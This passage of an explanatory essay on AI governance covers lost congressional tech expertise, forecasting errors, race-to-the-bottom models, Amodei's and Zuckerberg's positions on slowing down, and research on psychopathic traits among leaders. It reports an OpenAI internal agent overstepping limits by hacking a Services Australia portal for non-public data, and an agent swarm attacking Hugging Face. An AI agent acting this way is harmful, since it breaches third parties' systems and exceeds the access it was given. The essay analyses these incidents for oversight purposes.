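Congress used to have its own experts on technology, at the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 and funded from 1974. When a committee asked for a study, the office's staff gathered outside specialists, including people from industry and their critics, and wrote a long report on the technical questions. They normally set out several options and their likely effects, and left the choice to Congress. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, supervised the office. It published about 750 studies, on subjects including acid rain and missile defense, and cost about $20 million a year by the end.

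Republicans won both houses of Congress in the 1994 elections after promising to cut spending, and the office was easy to cut because it belonged to Congress. House Republicans called it wasteful and hostile to their party's interests. Some of them resented its skeptical work on President Ronald Reagan's plan for missile defense. Critics also complained that a study could take more than a year and arrive after the vote. Congress ended its funding in 1995 and the office closed, although the law that created it is still in force.

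No single body took its place. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions and writes briefings. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs, began doing some technology assessments in 2002 and set up a larger science and technology team in 2019. Both have many other duties. R Street Institute's *Republicans' cognitive dissonance about Congress* says that congressional committees have 33 percent fewer staff than in 1994, and that support agencies such as these two have 39 percent fewer. In June 2026 the director of the Congressional Research Service told a House panel that $1.6 million would help it hire AI specialists and obtain its own confidential AI model, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026). The service had already tried using AI to summarize bills, but fewer than 3 percent of the summaries met its standards.

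Other countries copied the American office, and some kept theirs. The Dutch Rathenau Institute, founded in 1986, still operates, while the Flemish parliament in Belgium abolished its institute in 2013. An institute that depends on a legislature for its budget can lose its funding when its findings annoy the majority. Building up expertise is also a partisan issue in the United States. In the survey by Jacobson and colleagues, support for building up government expertise in AI was about 31 percentage points lower among Republican state legislators than among Democratic ones.

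### How quickly knowledge goes out of date

A study that took more than a year would be a serious problem with AI, because even specialists have trouble keeping up. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. In November and December 2025 it asked them how well the best AI model would do on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was probably "substantially underestimating" progress.

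The set was small, though. A reader pointed out under the institute's article that GPT-5.2 had solved five of the 15 problems, and that four earlier models had solved three between them. The experts' forecast of 14 percent amounted to about two problems, so they were off by three.

A survey the next spring gave a similar result on another measure. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates the length of the software tasks a model can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

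If specialists can be wrong by years about a test in their own field, a legislator whose last briefing was a year ago has little chance of forecasting AI progress well. But the specialists' mistakes on these tests don't prove that the most dramatic predictions are right. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company heads' claims of imminent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. These executives see models before anyone else does, but they also raise money on what they say about them. An outsider can't easily tell which of these explains the difference.

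### What only the company can see

No government had ordered or observed the run in which an OpenAI model broke into an Australian government website. On June 19, 2026, in Australia (June 18 in the United States), OpenAI was running an internal agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it hacked a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructed these events from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released on November 23.

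The harm was small, as OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the Australian deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. People worried more about OpenAI's delay in reporting the incident. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's security team reviewed past runs and had recorded the incident by August 12. The company told nobody in Australia until September 10, when it emailed Services Australia's address for public tips.

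The agency's staff saw the email the next afternoon. They confirmed the flaw on September 15 and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on September 19, nine days after the email.

The email came 83 days after the break-in. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI apparently didn't know about the break-in because it hadn't examined the records it had of the run. It then knew for at least 29 days before the government did.

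On October 6 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized to a parliamentary committee in Sydney. Altman had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it told anyone. He also said his colleagues had seen a technical problem and wanted to contact technical staff, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. Both explanations point to poor judgment, but a company that only wanted to avoid bad publicity might have given the same ones.

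Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI hadn't sent the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI had by then notified more than 100 organizations worldwide of incidents in which its agents did things nobody had intended. Many of those organizations may have been as unaware as Services Australia. Even after the email, ministers had incomplete information. In September Marles said that the agent's contact with three other government sites, including the health institute's, appeared "entirely normal". That is hard to reconcile with the attempt to get the institute's non-public data.

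### Whether better information would change decisions

Australia is considering a law that would require companies to report such incidents, and Kwon said OpenAI would welcome one. A strict deadline could have removed most of the 29 days in which only OpenAI knew. It would not have shortened the earlier weeks, before OpenAI had noticed the incident, unless the law also required companies to monitor their agents. OpenAI says it now monitors models in real time during training, and that this let it warn the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. OpenAI said its review of old records was costing more than $500,000 a day, and a smaller company might not do one unless it had to.

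For disclosure to work, someone in government must also be able to understand the report. The New Jersey State Policy Lab (2024) suggests that the most influential advisers may be those already inside government, because politicians know them and see them regularly. Training is another option. A disclosure file from the House Committee on Ethics (2026) includes MIT's invitation to a House science committee aide for a 2026 seminar on AI for senior congressional staff. The Washington Examiner reported that the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit, has taught staff how to use language models. That is useful, but it won't teach them much about what happens inside an AI company.

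One objection to these remedies is that the experts often work for the industry or learn about it from the industry. The foundation where Hammond works runs a fellowship on AI policy for mid-career staff and co-sponsors a program for more senior policymakers that includes trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Such a trip may be the quickest way to learn what the newest models can do, but it also gives the companies a good opportunity to lobby. Someone with no ties to the companies may be more impartial but know less about unreleased models. Tufford and colleagues warn of a further problem on company boards, where the other directors may defer to a single specialist and stop asking questions.

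Two debates in Colorado suggest that the choice of experts can matter. In 2021 the state legislature considered a bill on how insurers use AI to set prices. Insurance associations and other business groups opposed it or asked for large changes, civil rights and consumer groups supported it, and no academics testified. It passed on a party-line vote. The next year, six academics testified for a bill that restricted facial recognition, and two industry witnesses testified against it. That bill won more Republican votes than the insurance bill had. Jacobson and colleagues think the academics may have helped. But the two bills covered different subjects, and the six academics were not a neutral panel, since they all took the same side. The former Office of Technology Assessment had a better method, because it brought industry and its critics together and had its own staff write the report.

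A second objection is that well-informed people still disagree. Murphy and colleagues found that about half the variation in their experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance that artificial general intelligence, under a demanding definition, would arrive by 2039, and a 25 percent chance that it would come after 2065, if it came this century at all. A minister who understood all of this would avoid some bad laws, such as the order to delete a line of code, but would still have to decide whether to act now and how much risk to accept.

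Informed leaders also race to build AI. Amodei and Hassabis know the technology as well as almost anyone, but both doubt that a company can slow down alone, so another briefing would probably not change what either man does. Better information changes a decision only when the person who receives it is willing and able to act differently. Services Australia met both conditions. Its staff took the portal offline within hours of confirming the flaw, and they could have done so a month earlier if OpenAI had emailed them in August.

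## The view that rules and competition matter more than the person

Some people think that leaders' actions depend mainly on the situation they are in, and that debates about their character and knowledge miss this. For example, the head of a frontier AI company who delays a model may lose customers, investors and employees, whereas Services Australia's staff lost nothing to a competitor when they took their portal offline.

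Two separate arguments support this view. Political philosophers have argued for centuries that institutions should be safe even under bad leaders, because sooner or later they will have some. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend partly on other people's choices, add that competition can push good and bad leaders toward the same decisions.

### Institutions for bad rulers

David Hume, in *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), endorsed political writers' maxim that "every man ought to be supposed a knave" when people design a constitution. A knave here is someone who cares only about his private interest. The designers should arrange each office so that even a knave serves the public by pursuing his own gain. Otherwise, Hume thought, people can rely only on their rulers' goodwill, which is "no security at all". Alexander Hamilton, one of the founders of the United States,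 later took the maxim from Hume's essay.

Hume thought it strange that the maxim that every man must be supposed a knave could be true in politics, when most people aren't knaves. He explained it by arguing that people behave worse in groups. A man fears disgrace less when he acts for his party than when he acts alone, because he can count on the party's approval whatever outsiders think. The same could happen in a company whose staff all believe in its mission.

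James Madison turned the maxim into a plan for the American government in *Federalist 51*, published in February 1788. He wanted the officials in each branch to have both the legal means and a personal motive to resist the others. For example, a president can veto a bill that takes away his powers, and he will want to because he would lose them otherwise. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," Madison wrote. He added that no government would be necessary if men were angels.

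A check needs information, authority and independence, and Madison's argument suggests it also needs a motive. A director with the power to halt a release may still allow it if she gains nothing by objecting and would have to quarrel with her colleagues.

Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher who wrote *The Open Society and Its Enemies* during the Second World War, worried about rulers' incompetence as well as their self-interest. As he explained in a later essay, The Economist's *The open society and its enemies revisited*, he thought political philosophers should ask how to organize institutions so that "bad or incompetent rulers can be prevented from doing too much damage", instead of asking "Who should rule?", as they had since Plato. According to the United States Studies Centre's *The writer who warned against rising authoritarianism*, Popper valued democracies because they let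 people dismiss their rulers "without bloodshed", and didn't claim that they choose wise policies.

Popper's question applies to more of the invented chief executives than Hume's maxim does. Penalties might restrain the ruthless Carla but not the well-meaning Ben. A person with the power to stop a launch could protect the public from both.

Frey, Stutzer and Benz (2001) set out two usual reasons for designing a system around its worst possible leader, before criticizing them. One is that people become knaves when nothing restrains them. The other is that harm may grow faster than badness does. If, for example, harm equaled the square of a leader's recklessness, ten leaders with a recklessness of one would do 10 units of harm in total. Nine leaders with a recklessness of zero and one with a recklessness of ten would have the same average recklessness but do 100 units of harm. A system that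 suited the average leader would fail badly in the second group. The second reason seems to apply to AI if a single release could cause a catastrophe.

### The case for trusting leaders

In *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues* (1997), Bruno Frey, an economist at the University of Zurich, argued that laws which treat citizens and politicians as likely cheats risk destroying their goodwill toward the state. Someone who behaves well because he thinks it is right may stop once the rules imply that he does it only out of fear. Economists call this crowding out, and a rule makes things worse if it drives out more good conduct than it compels.

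Samuel Bowles, another economist, illustrates Frey's warning with six day care centers in Haifa, Israel, that began to fine parents who collected their children late. Parents then came late about twice as often, and they kept doing so after the centers dropped the fine. They had probably felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting, and the fine made lateness look like a service they could buy.

The fine was only a few dollars, and a much larger one would probably have worked. Similarly, Bohnet and Frey found in a laboratory experiment that people kept their side of a contract when enforcement was strong or weak, but not when it was in between. One explanation is that people with little legal protection are careful whom they deal with, so honest people do better. With moderate protection they deal with almost anyone, and cheats still get away with it often enough to profit. By analogy, a half-effective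 company board might do harm if it reassured regulators enough that they stopped monitoring the company. But the players had little at stake, so the experiment is only weak evidence of how chief executives would behave.

In a survey of the research, Frey found crowding out in many countries and kinds of activity. He claimed only that it sometimes outweighs the ordinary effect of a penalty, so his finding is a reason to design penalties carefully rather than to do without them.

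For AI, the objection probably matters most in incident reporting. OpenAI emailed Services Australia about a breach that the agency might never have found. If every such email led to a large fine, the next company might keep quiet. Since the 1970s, US aviation regulators have dealt with this problem by waiving most penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a NASA program, though they still punish deliberate violations.

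Frey himself wanted a constitution strict enough to deter exploitation, as long as it also conveyed trust. *In defense of knavish constitutions*, a later article in *Public Choice*, goes further, arguing that politics turns people into knaves under any constitution and that strict limits cultivate virtue better than their absence does. This is at least plausible for a founder who spends years surrounded by people whose jobs depend on him.

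Jane Mansbridge, a political scientist at Harvard, argued for choosing leaders who need little policing. In *A "Selection Model" of Political Representation* (2008), she compared two ways to get good conduct from a representative. In the sanction model, voters assume that the representative's interests conflict with theirs, so they watch her and threaten to remove her. In the selection model, voters choose someone who already wants what they want, and that person then mostly explains her decisions to them instead of submitting to constant monitoring. Mansbridge thought selection was efficient when a representative faces unpredictable decisions, is hard to monitor and must act flexibly.

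Running a frontier AI company fits that description well. A board that hired a chief executive in 2024 could hardly have written instructions for the day a swarm of the company's agents attacked another business. Outsiders also see little of what happens during training. One might therefore conclude that selection is the right tool for AI leaders.

Selection works only if the board can recognize a candidate who shares its aims, and Carla would say the same things in an interview as Ana, the careful chief executive. With sanction, the board doesn't need to know a chief executive's aims, but it does need to find out what she did. Suppose Carla would gain $2 billion from an early launch and lose $8 billion if the directors discovered that she had hidden a test result. On average, she profits from launching early whenever the chance of discovery is below 25 percent. If the directors see so little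 that the chance is 10 percent, the threat won't stop her, and hiring Ana instead would have been their only real protection.

Selection works better than sanction when a board can judge character fairly well but can't see much of what a leader does afterwards, while sanction works better when the board can't tell good candidates from bad ones but bad conduct is soon discovered. An irreversible decision also needs a check that works before the leader acts, because every method of selection sometimes fails and a penalty would come too late. In practice the two tools overlap: Mansbridge argues that elections always both select and sanction leaders, and the same is true of appointments by a board.

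Both tools also need someone who can use them. Altman, Amodei and Musk helped found AI companies they now run or control, and Zuckerberg helped found Meta, which owns the AI business he controls, so no outside body first chose any of them from a field of candidates. Zuckerberg also holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so the other shareholders can't remove him.

### The race model

In Madison's plan, rivals can block one another. AI companies are rivals too, but Anthropic can't veto an OpenAI release. It can only try to release something better or sooner, which may make both companies less careful.

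*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem mathematically. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and a maximum, µ. The team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's own level of safety, so the losing teams' precautions don't reduce the danger.

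A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much it minds losing. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. When µ is large, teams differ widely in skill, and a team gains relatively little by skipping precautions. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

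For example, suppose that e = 1 and µ = 2, and that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01 ÷ µ, or 0.005. Winning instead of losing is worth s to the team, because its AI works with probability s, so the expected gain is 0.005 × s. But the team might have won anyway, and would now win with a less safe AI. With n teams, its chance of winning anyway is 1/n, so the expected loss is 0.01 ÷ n.

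With two teams, the loss from cutting safety is 0.005. The gain can't exceed that, because s is never more than 1, so both teams choose complete safety and there is no risk of disaster. With five teams, the loss falls to 0.002, and the gain exceeds it whenever s is above 0.4. All five teams therefore cut their safety to 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60 percent. A team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one, so it has less reason to worry about the danger it adds, but it gains just as much from cutting safety.

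Knowing more about capabilities makes the risk higher in this example. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster for e = 1 and µ = 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but its safety depends on the size of its lead. When e = 1 and the second team is 0.3 behind, the leader sets its safety at 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70 percent. AI companies publish test scores and release models that rivals can try, so they may be closer to this case than to the others.

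These patterns have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding more teams can lower the risk, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win. When enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capability than to know only their own.

The result doesn't undermine the case for reporting incidents, because the teams in the model learn about each other's capability, not each other's accidents. For example, OpenAI emailed Services Australia about a flaw in the agency's portal, and a rival who read the email would have learned little about how far ahead OpenAI was.

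### What the model leaves to the leader

Each team in the worked example understands the danger and would rather avoid it, but the risk with five teams is still 60 percent. This is the strongest argument that leaders are interchangeable.

But enmity may partly depend on the leader. If enmity (e) falls from 1 to 0.5 in the example with five teams and no information, each team raises its safety from 0.4 to 0.8, and the risk falls from 60 to 20 percent. Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams have the same enmity and leave out values above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. A malevolent leader might have a value above 1, so we can't conclude from the model that such a person would behave like everyone else.

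A decent leader can also have high enmity toward a rival. One who believes that a rival company is reckless, or that a dictatorship would abuse powerful AI, has good reason to mind losing and might cut corners as a result. Money also affects the incentive to race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the race model to a promise by companies to share extremely large profits. A company that expected a share of its rival's profits would have less reason to race.

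The model also leaves out customers, regulators and the option to pause, and each team chooses its safety only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to the maximum. When the danger from unsafe AI is low and the firms care enough about the near future, both always race. When the danger is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pausing until safety catches up is. At intermediate levels, both patterns are equilibria, and each firm does what it expects the other to do. In that range, the outcome might depend on whether rivals believe a leader's promises.

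A firm can make a race more dangerous even if it skips no safety tests. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that researchers use each generation of AI to study how to make AI safe. If companies replace models twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to work with each one, so they will probably have made less progress by the time AI becomes dangerously capable.

Some experimental evidence also supports this view. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants repeatedly chose between safe development and faster but unsafe development. They chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and their choices also depended on what their opponent had just done. Risk preferences alone didn't explain the results. This suggests that the same person would act differently in first place and in last, though the participants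 were playing a game and hadn't been selected for their ambition, as a company's leaders might be.

### Amodei's call to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described his own industry in similar terms. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" can make AI's risks worse, and that companies must improve their models more slowly.

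Two things had changed Amodei's mind about how much caution was enough. Since about that summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face, and Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's computers. He thought it would be a mistake to treat the attack as one company's failure, since milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

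Amodei said he saw little sense in a slowdown in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behavior. Current models are capable enough to study, and he thought even an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm that they had, but he was not asking them to stop training.

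He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do even if its rivals did not. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, he wanted an exemption from competition law for this, since an agreement between rivals to slow down may be illegal. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Possible agreements with China ranged from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

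In a passage quoted by The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, Amodei preferred regulation to a voluntary agreement because regulation "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". This preference would fit the race model. If companies that are careful but lose the race don't reduce the danger, a promise by the three most careful companies may achieve little.

A limit on speed, however, would be hard to enforce. The New Indian Express noted that the Cold War treaties Amodei took as a model capped missiles, which satellites could count. From outside, a data center where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions. The newspaper also saw a tension in his plan, which asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead over China at the same time.

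Other critics questioned his motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that an unregulated race was likely to end badly, but noted that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to go public. He did not think the industry should police itself. The American Conservative argued that heavy regulation would protect Anthropic from new competitors that couldn't afford to comply. Neither point shows that Amodei is insincere or that his proposals are bad, but both fit Hume's maxim. People should assume that a company proposes a rule for its own benefit, and then judge whether the rule is still worth having.

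In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would include required risk assessments, outside testing and limits on recursive self-improvement. Amodei also wrote that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it", which fits poorly with the idea that leaders are interchangeable. He believes a company can start a "race to the top". When people accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become more interested in the practice. If he is right, competition can reward caution as well as punish it, at least when talented staff care about it, but this is his own account of his company's influence.

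### Zuckerberg's disagreement

Mark Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown three days after Amodei's September essay. He wrote that "every lab has the responsibility and incentive to move at the pace required" for safe training, in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He argued that users wouldn't want agents that ignored their instructions and that companies would be liable for harm. According to Mathur's *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (2026), he said Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking rivals to wait. He also said Meta was using most of its computing power to serve people instead of racing toward recursive self-improvement, and that other companies could do the same.

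Zuckerberg in effect disputes the race model's formula for the score. Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety from capability, but safety could help a company win if customers prefer safe products. He is probably right about defects that customers notice, such as an agent that deletes the wrong files. He is less convincing about harm to non-customers. Services Australia was not a customer when an OpenAI agent breached its portal, and OpenAI had not released the agent, so no customer could have punished the company by going elsewhere. Legal liability could penalize companies for such harm, but only if the victim finds out about it and can prove who caused it.

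The delay of Muse is some evidence that a company can slow down alone and survive. Forlini (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* that Meta's models had caught up with the best by October. However, the explanation for the delay comes only from Zuckerberg, and companies also delay products because they aren't good enough. Forlini thought Meta's progress had ended any hope of pacing the frontier, since a joint effort fails if one party refuses to take part.

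### Whether rivals choose alike

Rivals in the same race reacted differently to the events of that summer, which counts against the view that competition makes leaders interchangeable. Amodei asked for a joint slowdown, Zuckerberg refused one, and OpenAI paused some of its training and held back a new model. Musk backed Amodei's call but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

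These differences don't prove that personality was the cause, because the companies were in different positions. A leading company benefits from a slowdown that preserves the current ranking, while a company that is behind wants to catch up. If Amodei and Zuckerberg had swapped jobs, each might have taken the other's view. OpenAI had just had a scandal and had discovered new problems with its own models. Zuckerberg, whose shareholders can't dismiss him, could accept a delay that might have led to another chief executive's dismissal.

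A company's position in the race doesn't explain everything, though. By Zuckerberg's account, Meta delayed Muse while it was still behind, even though the race experiment suggests that a company in that position would be less cautious. Amodei's views also changed within a year. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a critical review of an earlier Amodei essay, Zvi Mowshowitz read him as having accepted in January 2026 that others would go ahead regardless. By September he wanted to slow everyone down. The race had intensified in the meantime, so commercial pressure alone is a poor explanation for the change. New evidence about the danger, along with Anthropic's stronger position, is a better one.

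Leaders can also call for a slowdown without giving up much. The companies' actions differed less than their leaders' statements. None of them left the race, OpenAI's halts were short, and Anthropic had already dropped its pledge to pause. A different person in charge of any one of these companies would probably have kept building too. Studies of leadership changes are a better way to estimate how much the person matters, since they can compare the same company before and after.

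Competition explains less about decisions that barely slow a company down. No rival forced OpenAI to wait weeks before warning Services Australia. Sending an email would have taken a few minutes and would not have let Anthropic overtake it. Leaders have much more freedom to decide whether to warn a victim, tell directors about a failed test or answer a parliamentary committee in person. Some of these decisions matter a great deal because they determine whether anyone else can step in.

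Leaders also influence the rules under which they compete. Amodei is asking for a law that would bind every company, while Zuckerberg says companies can manage their own safety. If legislators listen to either of them, his opinion will affect how much pressure all the companies are under. Zuckerberg can also undermine a voluntary slowdown by himself, because the other companies have less reason to wait if Meta won't. A law that covered Meta would take that power away from him.

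## How common psychopathic traits are among leaders, and whether selection can keep them out

Competition still leaves some important decisions to leaders, such as whether to tell directors about a failed safety test. A callous leader could do a lot of harm through such decisions, so it matters how often callous people reach the top and whether those who choose leaders can recognize them.

Companies rarely let psychologists test their senior staff, so most estimates of psychopathic traits among leaders come from small or unusual groups. For comparison, *In Search of the Psychopathic Leader* (Palmen, 2021) cites estimates that 0.6 to 1.2 percent of the general population are psychopathic, though any such rate depends on where researchers set the cutoff.

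### A study of 203 managers

Paul Babiak, an organizational psychologist, had unusually good access to managers because seven companies had hired him as a consultant. *Corporate Psychopathy* (Babiak, Neumann and Hare, 2010) covers 203 people in the United States whom these companies had picked for management training. Babiak scored each person on Hare's Psychopathy Checklist. He met them, watched them at work, read their personnel files and talked to their bosses, colleagues and subordinates. He left out two items about criminal history that didn't apply to managers, and scaled up the other 18 to the usual maximum of 40 points.

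The average score was 3.6, and 80 percent of the managers scored 3 or less. But nine people (4.4 percent) scored at least 25, and eight of those nine (3.9 percent of the whole group) reached 30, the usual research threshold for psychopathy. About 15 percent of male offenders score that high.

To compare the managers with a large community sample, Babiak and colleagues converted the managers' scores to equivalent scores on a shorter version of the checklist. On that version, 5.9 percent of the managers reached the level that some researchers treat as possible psychopathy, compared with 1.2 percent of the community sample, but the managers' average score was slightly lower.

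The companies' own ratings of these managers were mixed. Managers with higher psychopathy scores got better ratings for communication, creativity and strategic thinking, with correlations of about 0.3 (on a scale from −1 to 1, where zero means two things are unrelated). They got worse ratings for managing people (−0.49) and teamwork (−0.71), and their bosses gave them lower performance appraisals (−0.41). Some high scorers were still on their company's list of people with high potential. Babiak and colleagues think that senior executives often judge potential by gut feeling, and that a charming manager can therefore keep rising despite poor results.

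The link between psychopathy scores and poor teamwork ratings may be weaker than it looks. Before scoring people for psychopathy, Babiak talked to their colleagues, and colleagues also supplied many of the companies' ratings. If a manager was unpopular for reasons unrelated to psychopathy, complaints about him could have both raised his psychopathy score and lowered his teamwork rating.

This sample can't give a rate for chief executives, because only 21 of the 203 people were chief executives, presidents or division presidents. Babiak and colleagues list the jobs of seven of the nine people who scored at least 25. None of those seven was in this top group, though the other two might have been. Even if none of the 21 had scored high, the true rate in such jobs could be as much as 13 percent, because at that rate a group of 21 would contain no high scorers about one time in 20. The companies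 had also chosen these people for their promise, and nobody scored them independently of Babiak.

### Where "one in five" came from

The Australian Psychological Society's *Corporate psychopaths common and can wreak havoc in business, researcher says* reports a much higher figure, from a talk that forensic psychologist Nathan Brooks gave in Melbourne in September 2016. He and his colleagues had found "clinically significant" levels of psychopathic traits in 21 percent of the 261 supply chain professionals they studied. These people manage companies' purchasing and deliveries and were not a sample of chief executives, though headlines soon claimed that one in five chief executives was a psychopath.

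The figure was also the highest in the range Brooks gave for studies of senior business people, which was 3 to 21 percent. His team had looked at about 1,000 people in all, and he called the supply chain study "the most interesting", according to The Independent. He said the rate was similar to that in prisons. His team may have used a looser test or cut-off than Babiak did, which seems more likely than supply chain managers resembling prisoners. The team was also developing a screening tool that it hoped businesses would use. That gave it an interest in finding a large problem, although it doesn't show that the figure is wrong.

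In June 2017, *Crime Psychology Review* retracted a related article by Brooks and his supervisor Katarina Fritzon, which reviewed earlier work on psychopathy in successful people. The notice gave no reason. Fritzon told Retraction Watch (2018) that she had accidentally paraphrased another student's thesis, having mistaken it for a draft by Brooks. Nothing in her account suggests that the results from the study of 261 professionals were faulty or withdrawn. The best reason to reject the claim about "one in five chief executives" is therefore that the study didn't test chief executives.

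Simon Croom, who worked with Brooks and Fritzon, later wrote a commentary for Fortune whose headline gave a lower figure (Croom, 2021, *12% of corporate leaders are psychopaths*). Estimates of 4, 12 and 21 percent probably differ mainly because the researchers tested different people and used different cutoffs.

### Whether people with these traits become leaders

Researchers can avoid choosing a cutoff for psychopathy by asking whether people with more psychopathic traits are more likely to lead. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) combined the results of 92 samples and found that people with stronger psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective once they led. Credé said there was "simply no evidence" that psychopaths staff every executive suite (Iowa State University, 2018).

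"Effective" here means rated highly by bosses, colleagues, subordinates and sometimes the leaders themselves. A chief executive who pleased his board by skipping safety tests might get a high rating, even if he endangered people outside the company.

Landay and colleagues also found signs that a moderate level of psychopathic tendencies may be better for a leader than a very low or very high one. In their summary of the research, Landay and Harms suggest that boldness helps a leader make hard decisions when other people are afraid, while recklessness and nastiness do damage at higher levels. They also found that men with these tendencies were more likely to become leaders, while women with them got lower ratings as leaders. Harms thought that men were "getting away with it". If so, the boards of AI companies may be too forgiving as well, since men run all of the leading American ones.

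Boldness seems to account for more of the link between psychopathic traits and leadership than callousness does. In *Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life*, a survey of 3,387 people, total psychopathy scores correlated at 0.13 with the number of leadership positions a person had held. The correlation was 0.15 for fearless dominance, which is close to boldness, and only 0.05 for coldheartedness. Critics of AI leaders worry mostly about coldheartedness, and a bold leader who cares about other people may be what a company needs in an emergency.

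The results for narcissism are similar. Grijalva, Harms and colleagues (2015), in *Narcissism and Leadership*, found a correlation of 0.16 between narcissism and becoming a leader, across 18 samples with 3,131 people. Narcissists are often outgoing, and outgoing people are more likely to become leaders. Among equally outgoing people, narcissists had no advantage. Narcissism was almost unrelated to how effective leaders were (a correlation of 0.03), although narcissists rated their own leadership highly. As with psychopathy, leaders with a moderate level of the trait seemed to be the most effective.

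Narcissists may be more likely to become leaders among people who barely know them. The correlation between narcissism and becoming a leader was 0.18 when the people judging had known the person for less than a week, and 0.09 when they had known the person for longer. Few studies covered longer acquaintance, so this difference could be due to chance. If it is real, an investor who backs a founder after two meetings is poorly placed to judge him, and a board would do better to ask people who have worked with a candidate for years.

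There is less evidence on Machiavellianism, and it points the other way. *Predicting Leader Emergence with Bright and Dark Traits* (Conard, 2020) found that leaders were less Machiavellian than other people. After accounting for the overlap between traits, Conard found that Machiavellianism no longer predicted who led, but being outgoing, dominant and open to new experience did. This was a single study, and skilled manipulators have good reason to hide their attitudes from researchers.

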